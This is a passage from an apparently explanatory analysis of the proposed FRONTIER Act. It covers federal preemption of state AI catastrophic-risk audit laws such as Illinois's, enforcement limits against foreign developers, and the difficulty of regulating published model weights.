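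The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning audits for catastrophic risk, transparency about that risk, and incident reporting. Its sponsors want a uniform standard to "prevent a patchwork of state regulations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). Illinois would probably lose if it argued that its audit duty isn't new, because the bill forbids enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the Illinois law as one of the targets.

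The bill would displace state laws as soon as it took effect, but the first federal compliance audit wouldn't be due for a year, and Halden might not have to undergo any audit in the meantime. AVERI's request to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready would close that gap. Penalties could also fall. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation, and its law doesn't clearly cap a continuing violation at a daily amount.

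States would keep some influence. Illinois could refuse to buy AI systems from companies without a recent audit, because the bill leaves states free to set rules for their own purchases. Illinois could also regulate how water utilities use AI, as long as it didn't impose duties on the developers. Because the bill covers only catastrophic risk, it wouldn't displace a state law about auditing training data for copyright, though federal copyright law might.

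### Foreign developers and published weights

The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", wherever it is based. A Chinese company that sold access to a frontier model in the United States could therefore owe the same reports and audits as Halden. But an American auditor might never get into its offices. The company could also ignore a fine if it had no American assets, because courts generally won't collect a penalty for a foreign government.

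The government would have more power over the company's American partners. An emergency order would bind anyone who knew about it and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer, which could include a cloud provider running the model for American customers. The ordinary audit duties have no equivalent clause. Congress could bar American cloud providers and app stores from offering unaudited companies' frontier models, but customers could still reach a foreign website directly, and a foreign government might treat the rule as a trade barrier.

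Published weights are harder to control. Once a developer has put them online, people can copy them to thousands of computers within hours. An emergency order could make the developer take down its own copy and stop working on new versions, but it wouldn't bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights and was using them independently. Some strangers who had modified the model might count as frontier developers. The Secretary could issue orders against them, but would have to find them first. A copyright owner whose novel was contained in the weights would have a similar problem, since a court could order the developer to destroy its copies but couldn't reach every copy held by others.

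The only dependable time to audit an open-weight model is before the developer publishes its weights. The bill doesn't guarantee an audit by then, because a top-tier developer could train and publish a model between two of its licensed auditor's reports, and a middle-tier developer wouldn't have a licensed auditor. Congress could require a favourable assessment before any company published the weights of a frontier model. That would slow open research and have no effect on weights already published abroad.
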